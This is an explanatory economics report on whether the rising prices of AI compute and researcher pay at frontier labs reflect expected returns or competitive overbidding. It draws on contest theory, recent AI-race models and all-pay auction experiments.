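# Compute Prices and Researcher Pay at the AI Frontier: Expected Returns or Overbidding?

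## How computing power and researchers are bought at the AI frontier

Frontier AI developers, or AI labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones outside China are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI, which began as Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for computing power, or compute, which consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. They also compete for a small pool of researchers who know how to turn compute into better models. Prices for both have climbed steeply, and people who follow the industry disagree about why. Buyers may be paying what they can reasonably expect to earn back, or competition may be pushing them to pay more than that.

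### What the labs buy, and from whom

A lab uses compute for experiments, training (the long computation that fits a model to its data) and inference (running the finished model for customers). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and everything else. Inference can bring in revenue immediately, while the return on a training run depends on a model that does not exist yet.

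Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and other uses. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over time, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

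OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent most of it from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent). Meta is also a hyperscaler, but it builds mostly for its own use. Together with Oracle, these four companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to another Epoch AI estimate. Labs also rent from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Anthropic has agreed to pay two of them, Nscale and Lambda, up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

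Labs that rent computing power on this scale sign contracts years ahead. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had committed about $895 billion by 30 September 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The figure comes from the company's revised prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which covers the first version of the filing, reports that Anthropic owes at least $114.5 billion of its commitments to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. When a lab needs more compute than such contracts provide, it buys more at short notice and pays extra. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term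 commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at significantly higher prices than under multiyear contracts. Anthropic blamed these purchases in large part for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

Buyers and sellers of computing power overlap more than in most industries. Amazon and Google have invested about $18 billion and $23 billion in Anthropic. They also rent it chips, resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and build competing models. SpaceX rents Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So the price in a deal can reflect more than the value of the chips, such as the supplier's stake in the customer.

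Researchers sell their labor individually, mostly to the same labs that buy computing power, and there are no list prices. The number of people is small relative to the money involved. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees of every kind at the end of September 2026, and only some of them design and run its largest training runs.

Compute and researchers make each other more valuable. When Mark Zuckerberg recruited for Meta's lab, he offered enormous pay and promised "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. A researcher whose idea makes computation 5% cheaper saves $500 million a year for a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute, but only $5 million for one that spends $100 million. Rising compute budgets would therefore push up researcher pay even if nobody misjudged anything.

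### Why supply responds slowly

Economists call supply inelastic when a higher price brings out little extra quantity. They measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose buyers want *g* per cent more of a good than before at any given price. If supply has elasticity *s*, and demand falls off with price at elasticity *d*, then for small changes the price rises by roughly

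*g* ÷ (*s* + *d*) per cent.

If demand at a given price grows by 10% (*g* = 10) and the price elasticity of demand is 0.4 (*d* = 0.4), the price rises by 5% when supply is fairly elastic, at 1.6, and by 20% when supply is nearly fixed, at 0.1. When supply is slow to respond, a modest increase in demand may therefore be enough to cause a large price jump.

Chip supply is very slow to expand. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) runs most of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. Three added factories for its 3-nanometre chips should start volume production in early 2027, late 2027 and 2028. Until then, TSMC can still increase supply somewhat by converting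 older production lines and getting more out of existing ones. Wei said his confidence in demand came partly from checking with the cloud companies that buy from TSMC's customers. TSMC's expansion is therefore weak evidence that AI spending will pay off, because it relies partly on the cloud companies' own judgement, which is in dispute.

A finished AI chip also needs packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. It looks less rigid than chipmaking proper. Industry estimates have TSMC more than doubling packaging output between 2026 and 2027, though according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* the tools now take up to eight months to arrive, and TSMC reportedly ordered this year's without haggling over the price. (The 20% rise is a report that TSMC has not confirmed.)

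Memory is in tighter supply. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's main type of memory chip, and the fast version that AI chips need competes for the same silicon wafers as the memory in ordinary computers, as Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains. Memory makers have moved production towards AI, so some of the extra memory AI buyers get would otherwise have gone to makers of PCs and games consoles. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

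These parts have to arrive together, because a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. According to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ talebi çip arzını aştı*, Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, gave this as a reason the company now plans capacity with suppliers three to five years ahead instead of one or two. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is paying for its suppliers' expansion. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six of them for capacity that arrives in 2027 and 2028. Data centres also need electricity, and a site that draws as much as a city has to wait for a grid connection or its own generators. High prices do increase supply, but most of the increase comes years later.

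Training new researchers takes even longer. A doctorate takes around five years, and the experience labs pay most for, running very large training runs, is hard to get outside a lab that has the chips. In the short run, higher salary offers mostly move researchers from one lab to another, so a single lab can fill a shortage by hiring, but the labs as a group can do so only slowly.

### What a price is evidence of

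The price of a good is about what it is worth to the marginal buyer, the one who would drop out if the price rose slightly. Other buyers value it at least as much, perhaps far more.

Suppose five buyers each want one block of a million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for an hour). The seller charges the highest price at which every block sells. With four blocks for sale, that price is $4 per GPU-hour. Then either every buyer comes to value compute twice as much, or valuations stay the same and supply falls to two blocks.

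| Buyer | Start: four blocks, price $4 | Valuations double: four blocks, price $8 | Supply halves: two blocks, price $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI lab | worth $12, buys | worth $24, buys | worth $12, buys |
| Second AI lab | worth $8, buys | worth $16, buys | worth $8, buys |
| Team that ranks adverts | worth $6, buys | worth $12, buys | worth $6, drops out |
| Drug-design start-up | worth $4, buys | worth $8, buys | worth $4, drops out |
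| University | worth $3, priced out | worth $6, priced out | worth $3, priced out |

The price doubles in both cases, but the buyers' total gain (what the blocks are worth to them minus what they pay) rises from $14 million to $28 million when valuations double and falls from $14 million to $4 million when supply halves. An observer who saw only the price couldn't tell whether AI had become much more useful or a factory fire had cut supply.

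The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, a year in which rental prices per GPU-hour also rose. A cut in supply cannot produce that combination, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Price and quantity together can show that buyers want more compute, but not why. If the valuations in the third column doubled because each buyer now feared losing its customers to a competitor with more chips, price and quantity would be the same as if they had doubled for any other reason.

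The marginal buyer may also be someone other than a frontier lab. In the example, it is a drug-design start-up until supply halves. In reality, Epoch AI estimates that the five big labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with the rest going to advertising systems, smaller model makers and many others. A general rental price may therefore be a poor guide to what a GPU-hour is worth to OpenAI. Individual deals can be more informative. When SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, it showed that it preferred Anthropic's money to the use of those chips.

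Some prices are also too low to show how much the marginal buyer would pay. TSMC's Wei described capacity as very tight, which means customers wanted more chips at TSMC's prices than it could make. When a seller rations its goods, buyers who get an allocation can charge their own customers more and keep the difference.

### Expected returns or overbidding

The first explanation is that prices reflect expected returns, meaning what a buyer can reasonably forecast earning from a purchase, averaged over good and bad outcomes. Executives mostly take this view. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that even $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 would leave Amazon short of the capacity its customers wanted, according to an August report in Hindustan Times. Anthropic similarly says in its prospectus that its growth is limited by the supply of compute, not by a lack of buyers,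 according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Both statements may well be true, but Amazon sells compute and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so both had a reason to emphasize strong demand.

The rival explanation is overbidding. The same Hindustan Times report mentions concerns that technology chief executives are investing too much for fear of missing out. But "overbidding" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

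A mistaken bid is one that the buyer's own information did not justify. Auctions can easily produce such bids because the highest bidder for something of uncertain value tends to be whoever overestimated it most, an effect called the winner's curse. Compute buyers also have plenty of room to misjudge how much capacity they need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if he bought capacity for revenue growing tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". But a bad outcome does not prove that the bid was a mistake. A lab that pays $1 billion for a one-in-four chance of earning $6 billion has made a good bet, even though it will lose its money three times out of four, because the expected return is $1.5 billion.

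Labs can each have good reason to make bids that cancel each other out, even though they lose money as a group. Suppose two labs share a market worth $10 billion, and each can spend $4 billion on extra compute that does nothing except win customers from the other. If neither spends, each earns $5 billion. If only one spends, it takes the whole market and earns $6 billion after paying for the compute, while the other earns nothing. If both spend, they split the market again and earn $1 billion each. Spending is the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both spend. Together they spend $8 billion without changing their market shares, though neither has misjudged anything. The next section covers the economic theory of contests, which works out how far such spending goes. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this pressure in practice, where a firm that builds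 too much capacity risks financial trouble and one that builds too little risks losing its users to competitors. Real compute also makes models better, so the spending cancels out only in part, and customers may gain even where the labs do not.

A transferring bid moves money to the seller and changes nothing else. In the five-buyer example, when valuations double, the price rises by $4 and the seller receives an extra $16 million, but the same four buyers get the same four blocks. The money is not wasted, and over time it may even pay for new factories. Doubling a researcher's pay to match a rival's offer is also a transfer if the researcher stays. A cancelling bid, by contrast, uses up electricity, chips and engineers' time that could have gone elsewhere.

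These explanations can all be true at once. A lab in a race where rivals' spending cancels out may earn a fair expected return on its last purchase, because the alternative is to lose its customers, and some of what it pays will be a transfer to Nvidia. Rising prices are consistent with all the explanations, so the table shows where they differ. It includes state-backed investors, such as sovereign wealth funds and companies that governments own or direct, because they may invest by different rules.

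| Evidence | Expected returns | Mistaken bid | Cancelling bid | Transferring bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rental prices | Hold up as new capacity opens, because customers fill it | Drop once capacity opens; chips sit idle | Jump when a rival buys, even with customer demand unchanged | Rise while the quantity of compute barely moves |
| Researcher pay | Follows what a researcher adds to revenue or saves in compute | Ends in early exits and abandoned projects | Jumps after a rival's offer; research teams duplicate one another's work | Rises while the same people do the same work |
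| State-backed deals | Terms match what private investors accept | Private investors decline the same terms | Governments match one another's spending | Public money ends up with chip sellers and landlords |
| Company accounts | Revenue covers the cost of chips over their working life | Write-downs and cancelled leases | Revenue grows, but each round of spending absorbs the profit | Profits gather at suppliers, not at labs |
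| Model prices and use | Use grows at prices well above running costs | Use falls short of forecasts | Use grows while competition pushes prices towards cost | No change in use; labs absorb the higher cost of compute |
| Financial markets | Buyers' shares rise on news of spending | Buyers' shares fall when results arrive | One firm's spending lowers its rivals' shares | Suppliers' shares rise and buyers' fall |

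## What economic theory says about rivals who spend to win

Economists call a competition a contest when every entrant pays its costs whether or not it wins, unlike an ordinary auction, where losing bidders keep their money. Lawsuits and election campaigns are contests, and so is the competition between AI labs, since a lab that ends up with the second-best model still has to pay for its chips and staff. Economists use contest theory to work out how much the entrants will spend in total and compare that with the prize. Rent dissipation is the fraction of the prize that entrants use up in trying to win it, where "rent" means profit beyond what a business needs to keep going.

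The two labs in the earlier example could spend either $4 billion or nothing. Real labs can choose any budget, and their choice depends heavily on what a small lead is worth.

### When spending buys a proportional share

In the most widely used model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a lab that accounts for 30% of the spending has a 30% chance of winning. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that the 30% can also be a share of the prize. That reading suits AI better, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have paying customers at the same time.

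Suppose one lab spends *x* while its rivals together spend *R*. Its expected profit is

*V* · *x* ÷ (*x* + *R*) − *x*.

One more dollar of spending raises the lab's expected winnings by *V* · *R* ÷ (*x* + *R*)², so the lab keeps adding money until that expression falls to 1. If all the labs are alike, each spends the same *x*, its rivals spend *R* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*n*²*x*) = 1. Solving for *x* gives

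spending per lab = (*n* − 1)*V* ÷ *n*², and total spending = (*n* − 1)*V* ÷ *n*.

With a prize of $100 billion, two labs spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion together. Each expects to win half the prize and keep $25 billion after costs. Neither can gain by changing its budget alone. A lab that raised its budget to $30 billion would expect to win $54.5 billion and keep $24.5 billion, and one that cut its budget to $20 billion would expect to keep $24.4 billion. Five labs spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion together, and each expects to keep only $4 billion. As more labs join, total spending approaches the whole prize.

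The formula assumes that each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Corchón also covers contests in which that chance depends on each rival's spending raised to a power *ε*, which makes total spending *ε*(*n* − 1)*V* ÷ *n*. Two labs competing for $100 billion then spend $75 billion if *ε* is 1.5 and the full $100 billion if *ε* is 2. Above 2, neither lab has a best fixed budget, and each has to vary its spending unpredictably. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that rivals who play their best responses still never spend more than the prize together, on average. In the AI market, *ε* depends on how many customers switch when one model becomes slightly better than another. Customers who have built their software around one lab's model switch slowly, which keeps *ε* low.

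Spending on AI also makes the market bigger, and Corchón's version includes this effect. If every dollar that two labs spend adds 20 cents to the $100 billion prize, each lab spends $31.25 billion instead of $25 billion, and the prize grows to $112.5 billion. Each lab's profit is still $25 billion, because the labs' extra spending equals the growth in the prize. Customers may be much better off with the improved models, but the labs' profits don't measure that gain.

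The number of competitors also depends on costs. If two labs get a full dollar's worth of progress from each dollar and a third gets 50 cents or less, the third does best to spend nothing. Counting the firms that could train a frontier model therefore overstates the rivalry.

### When the highest bid takes everything

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins the entire prize and everyone pays their own bid. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out every equilibrium of this game for bidders who know what the prize is worth to one another.

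When two equal labs compete for a $100 billion prize, neither can safely choose a predictable budget. If one always spent $60 billion, the other would spend slightly more and win the whole prize. In equilibrium, each lab picks its budget at random, with every amount from zero to $100 billion equally likely. A lab that spends $30 billion wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings equal its spending. The same is true of any other amount in that range. Each lab therefore expects to make no profit, and the two spend an average of $50 billion each, which adds up to the whole prize. The randomness reflects that neither lab can reliably guess what the other will spend.

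Total spending equals the $100 billion prize only on average. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1999) shows that the total exceeds the prize exactly half the time with two bidders, and 44% of the time with a very large number. If one lab bids $80 billion and the other $70 billion, the industry has spent $150 billion on a $100 billion prize and the loser is out $70 billion, though neither lab has made an error. Write-downs and cancelled leases are therefore weaker evidence of mistaken bids than they look, since a contest between sensible firms also produces them.

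Rivals spend less when one values the prize more than the other. Baye and colleagues restate a result from Arye Hillman and John Riley for two such bidders. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion to a leading lab and $60 billion to a weaker one. The weaker lab never bids above $60 billion, so the leader has no reason to either. The weaker lab stays out 40% of the time. On average, the leader spends $30 billion and the weaker lab $18 billion, for a total of $48 billion. If the prize were worth $60 billion to both, they would spend an average of $60 billion between them. Raising its value to one lab by $40 billion therefore lowers total spending by a fifth. Spending should be heaviest when labs are closely matched, and it should ease if one pulls far ahead, even if AI has become more valuable in the meantime.

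### Spending to avoid a loss

In the theory described so far, a lab that stays out loses nothing. A company with an existing business may lose money even if it stays out. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, and a rival's AI assistant could take some of that revenue whether or not Google competes.

If the winner gains *W* and the loser forfeits *L* of profits it already has, each firm is bidding for the difference between winning and losing, *W* + *L*. With *W* = $60 billion and *L* = $40 billion, two equal firms in an all-pay auction bid as though the prize were $100 billion. Together they spend $100 billion on average for a gain of $60 billion, and each expects to end up $40 billion worse off. A firm that bids nothing while its rival competes loses $40 billion for certain, so bidding is no worse, and each firm is doing the best it can given the other's behaviour.

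The proportional contest gives a milder result. The same two firms each spend $25 billion and expect to lose $15 billion, whereas each would expect to gain $10 billion if neither spent anything.

Goswami (2026) applies this argument to AI in *The AI Investment Cycle*, claiming that investing heavily is the dominant choice for any large firm because falling behind threatens its survival, while overinvesting only loses money. "Dominant" is too strong for the contests above, where the best budget depends on what rivals spend. The argument also holds only if the threat is real and the spending averts it. If customers would keep using Google's search engine anyway, or would leave no matter how much Google spent on chips, *L* shouldn't affect its bids.

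A loss that every firm suffers, whoever wins, does not affect the bids, because it leaves the gap between winning and losing unchanged. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies this to a race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. In Tan's model, even the possibility of a huge worldwide disaster does not slow the race, because a lab that holds back would still suffer if its rival went ahead and caused one. This result depends on the assumptions that the lab in second place gets almost nothing and that the rival will not hold back too.

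### Patent races and crowded markets

In a patent race, firms that spend more on research are more likely to make an early discovery, and the first to succeed gets the patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for its research in one lump sum at the start. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning but not its costs, so each firm invests less, although the group invests more in total. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms instead pay month by month until one wins, and an extra rival leads each firm to spend more. The extra rival shortens the race, so each firm can afford a higher monthly rate, and each has more to lose by being slow.

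The part of Anthropic's long-term commitments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity resembles Loury's lump sum, while a lab's salaries and the compute it buys at short notice resemble the monthly bill in Lee and Wilde's version. A new competitor could therefore push a lab to spend more on researchers while making it more cautious about ten-year data-centre contracts.

Other assumptions fit AI badly. A patent protects one winner for years, but no patent stops a rival lab from training a comparable model. Imitation makes the prize for being first smaller and shorter-lived, so labs should spend less to win it. A lab that trains the second-best model also keeps its chips, which it can use to serve customers or rent out, whereas a drug company that loses a patent race has little use for its failed experiments.

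If a lab eventually recovers 40 cents of each dollar it spends on chips through other uses, each dollar has a net cost of 60 cents. Under Corchón's formula, two labs competing for $100 billion then buy about $83 billion of chips between them instead of $50 billion, but their net cost is still $50 billion. Treating all of their capital expenditure as the cost of the contest would overstate that cost by two-thirds.

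Rivals can also waste money just by entering a market. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston explained in 1986 that a firm considering entry counts the customers it would take from existing firms as a gain, though those sales add nothing to the industry's total. Suppose AI customers pay $12 billion a year above running costs, however many labs there are, and each lab has fixed costs of $2 billion a year. Labs keep entering until six share the market. If one lab could have served everybody equally well, the $10 billion a year spent on the other five is duplication.

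Their result assumes that firms sell similar products at prices above running costs. It weakens, and can reverse, when newcomers offer something different. AI labs partly fit this assumption. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang (2026) assumes customers care how good a model is relative to its competitors, so each lab's innovation destroys some of the value of what its rivals have built. But in Zhang's analysis, cheaper AI also leads business customers to adopt software agents that use far more compute, so the market grows as labs compete for it.

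Competition can also reduce spending. In *Power Couple?*, a 2026 study of AI growth and renewable energy, two AI developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition lowers what each developer earns from extra capability, and a dominant developer has the stronger incentive to expand its compute. A contest model with a fixed prize omits this effect. When rivals cut prices, some of the prize goes to customers, which leaves less for the labs to win.

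### Investing now or waiting

A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and nobody knows how much demand there will be when it opens. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains why a firm may sensibly delay a project that already looks profitable. Building now gives up the option to wait and learn more. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will turn out to be worth either $18 billion or $6 billion, with equal chances. Building now has an expected profit of $2 billion. If the company can learn which case it faces by waiting a year, it will build only in the good case, and its expected profit is $4 billion, or about $3.6 billion after discounting at 10%.

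Competition makes the option to wait less valuable. If a rival might take the customers during that year, waiting is worth $3.6 billion only when the rival stays away. Once the chance of losing the market exceeds 45%, the company should build immediately, even though there is a 50% chance that the building will be worth $4 billion less than it cost. Economists call this pre-emption. In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 model, rivals invest earlier for fear of coming second, until going first is worth no more than following. But Tan describes a 2002 result by Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both rivals to hold back.

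Being able to resell a data centre also makes early investment less risky. If the company could sell its disappointing data centre for $8 billion, building now would have an expected profit of $3 billion, and an 18% chance of losing the market would be enough to justify it. Renting out chips reduces the risk too, as when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. But these options work best when only one firm has misjudged demand. If AI demand disappoints everywhere, every owner will try to sell the same specialised hardware at once, and the data centre may not sell for $8 billion.

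Long lead times are a reason not to follow Dixit and Pindyck's advice to wait for better information, because a buyer that waits loses its place in the queue for chips, memory and grid connections. Firms can pay to keep some flexibility, as Anthropic did with its short-term compute. Part of the premium for short-term compute over multiyear contracts pays for that flexibility.

### Who gets the money when supply is fixed

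When labs bid for a fixed stock of chips, their extra spending goes to the seller, whereas the contests above treat spending as if it used something up. Suppose a seller has two million chips and divides them among labs in proportion to their budgets. If each lab's share of a $100 billion market equals its share of the chips, this is the proportional contest described earlier. Two labs spend $50 billion in total, or $25,000 per chip. If three more labs join, the five spend $80 billion, or $40,000 per chip. The number of chips and the size of the market have not changed, but the labs' joint profit has fallen from $50 billion to $20 billion, and the other $30 billion has gone to the seller.

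This is a transferring bid, and a bidding war for researchers works the same way if labs can hire only from one another. (Why a few people receive so much more than their colleagues is a question for the section on researcher pay.)

Even a transfer can leave society worse off. In the earlier example of five buyers, the drug-design start-up got $4 million of value from its block of GPU-hours. A lab might pay more than that for the same block just to take customers from another lab. The lab's gain would be its rival's loss, and the drug research would not happen. A fixed supply prevents the labs from building too many chips, but it doesn't ensure that the chips go where they are most useful.

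Over a few years supply grows, and the transfer gradually becomes spending on real resources. High chip prices lead manufacturers to build factories, and high pay leads students to train as AI researchers. The new factories are wasteful if the labs want the extra chips only to match one another. If customers value what the chips produce, the high price has usefully increased supply. Nvidia's high profits also lead other firms to spend money competing to take its place.

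### What the new AI race models predict

The most direct estimate of overbidding comes from *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It models the AI boom as a contest for a few dominant positions and calibrates the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, so a third of their spending is excessive. Where demand is less elastic, they invest around three times as much, and two-thirds is excessive. But the model assumes that a few winners take most of the revenue, so these figures estimate how much overinvestment such a market would cause without establishing that AI is one. The model also predicts that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that firms committing early using debt make a bust more likely. These predictions are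 easier to check, but only if a bust occurs.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the contest from other reasons for moving fast. Labs in his model divide their compute between customers, safety work and capabilities research. Faster research brings a lab closer to the commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three labs choose to put half their compute into research. At that pace, slowing down by a month would lower accumulated risk by 8.3 points on his scale. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the risk can justify forgoing 0.75 points of that reduction, and he attributes the rest to the contest. But the half share is an assumption, so the strength of the contest is inferred from assumed behaviour. Gan presents his numbers as an illustrative scenario.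 For takeoff periods (the time AI needs to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts) shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the half share.

His model makes two predictions. Adding labs makes each one race harder, as in Lee and Wilde's patent race, though under a different assumption about how the risk is divided, each lab's research share can fall. If labs publish every finding immediately, the contest disappears because no lab can get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, but a testable version of this prediction is that labs should devote less of their compute to research in periods when rivals copy their advances quickly.

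How far rivals go also depends on what they know about one another's plans. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology whose risk of disaster grows as it improves. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that kept wrongly assuming its rival was about to stand still. When news of a stop arrives late, they can go further, and with very poor information they may never stop. Better information does not always help, because a firm that can quickly verify a rival's stop may prefer to wait and stop second. The model concerns how far firms push a technology under shared danger, so it offers little guidance on what a GPU-hour should cost, but it gives a reason to watch what happens to spending plans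 after one lab visibly cuts back.

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) doesn't mention AI, but it studies a leader and a challenger who compete repeatedly and can swap places, much as labs do with successive generations of models. If each round is sufficiently lopsided, total spending can come close to the full value of the prize after only a few rounds. Labs in such a contest could earn good profits on one model and still make almost nothing over several generations.

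*Search Contests* (2026) models rivals who pay for one attempt after another and keep their best result, which fairly describes a lab running experiments. With three labs, a $60 billion prize and attempts that cost $1 billion each, every lab makes 20 attempts on average, and total spending equals the prize. Doubling the number of labs halves the attempts per lab and leaves total spending unchanged. These results don't depend on how good the typical attempt is, so anyone who knew the prize, the cost of an attempt and the number of rivals could test the model directly. Outsiders can see the cost and the number of rivals, but not the prize.

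*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which people who are wealthier when advanced AI arrives will control more of its labour, so everyone saves to get a bigger share. Savings and interest rates then rise together, whereas extra saving normally pushes rates down. With moderate assumptions, one-year interest rates start at 9.85% or 16.34%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival the model uses, and households save around 80% of their income, a figure the paper calls extreme. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. If savings and interest rates rose together, it would be a sign that investors are competing for position as well as expecting growth.

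### Why the amount of spending cannot reveal its cause

Total spending in the proportional contest is (*n* − 1)(*W* + *L*) ÷ *n* if there are two rivals, or if there are more and every loser suffers the loss. An outsider who sees only the total can't work out *n*, *W* or *L* from it. Each contest below produces total spending of $80 billion, and if the labs are bidding for a fixed two million chips, the price in each is $40,000 per chip.

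| Contest | Labs | Winner's gain (*W*) | Loser's loss (*L*) | Average spending per lab | Labs' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, large prize | 2 | $160 billion | none | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| Proportional, many rivals | 5 | $100 billion | none | $16 billion | $20 billion |
| Highest bid takes all | 2 | $80 billion | none | $40 billion | zero on average |
| Proportional, spending out of fear | 2 | $60 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion | −$120 billion |

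In all four, every lab does the best it can. Adding errors makes the problem worse, because even the direction of their effect is uncertain. One would expect overconfident labs to spend too much, but *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that strong overconfidence can lower spending, with the result depending on the number of rivals. In the simple proportional contest, suppose every lab believes its own money is twice as effective as it really is. Two such labs competing for $100 billion spend about $44 billion instead of $50 billion, because each thinks it is already ahead. Five such labs spend about $111 billion instead of $80 billion, more than the prize is worth. (People in laboratory contests often spend more than these formulas imply, as the next section explains, and the winner's curse can add to the excess when the value of the prize is uncertain.)

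Some economists nevertheless infer expected profits from spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms put into capital expenditure in 2025, and from forecasts that they would roughly double it in 2026. They reason that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and calculate that the firms must be expecting AI to add 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. The calculation is wrong if the firms are in the contest in the table's last row, where they spend $80 billion while expecting to lose money. The threat of bankruptcy limits the error, because no firm can keep spending this way for long unless its existing business makes enough money to pay for it. The largest technology firms do have such businesses, and may be spending to protect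 them.

Changes in spending are more informative than its level. If chip prices rise because the prize has grown, each existing lab's budget should grow. If they rise because new rivals have arrived, each existing lab's budget should shrink in the proportional contest, even though total spending rises. But in Lee and Wilde's race, existing firms also spend more when a newcomer arrives, so a larger budget could have either cause. The test works better for long-term commitments, which fit Loury's assumptions, than for monthly bills.

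Separating the hope of gain (*W*) from the fear of loss (*L*) requires a different comparison. A start-up has no existing business to defend, so its bids should reflect *W* alone, while a hyperscaler that bids more for the same chips may also be bidding to avoid *L*. Anthropic seems a suitable start-up for this comparison, except that two of its big investors, Amazon and Google, have large existing businesses to defend.

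## What experiments and past bidding contests show

Outsiders cannot tell whether a bid is sensible unless they know what the prize is worth. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the prize, so they can measure how much people overbid. Past contests between companies are harder to interpret, but because they are over, researchers can check who made money.

### Students bidding for a known prize

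In *All-pay auctions*, Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) had 120 economics undergraduates bid in groups of 4, 8 or 12 for a prize of 100 points, worth about $1.35. The highest bidder won the whole prize, and everyone paid their bid. Each group played ten rounds, and an assistant read out every bid after each round. The students knew exactly what the prize was worth and had passed a quiz on the rules.

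In theory, total bids should have averaged 100 points and exceeded the prize in about half the rounds, but they exceeded it in 141 of 150. By the tenth round, groups were still paying two to three times the prize on average. Only four students finished with a profit, of at most 19 points, and 102 finished with a loss.

The winning bid exceeded the 100-point prize in only eight rounds, though, and averaged between 87 and 95 points depending on group size. Most of the excess came from the losers' bids, which were added to a winning bid already close to the full prize. If the AI race works the same way, the leading lab could appear to have paid a reasonable price while the industry as a whole lost heavily.

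Total bids fell as players gained experience, but they still exceeded the prize. In groups of 12, they fell from 490 points in the first round to 240 in the last, and in groups of four from 250 to 205. Many players stopped bidding. In groups of 12, more than seven players bid in the first round, but by the last round only three to five players per group did, whatever the group's size. The experiment took about half an hour, so the students learned quickly, while a lab that signs a multi-year compute contract may wait years to learn the result of one round.

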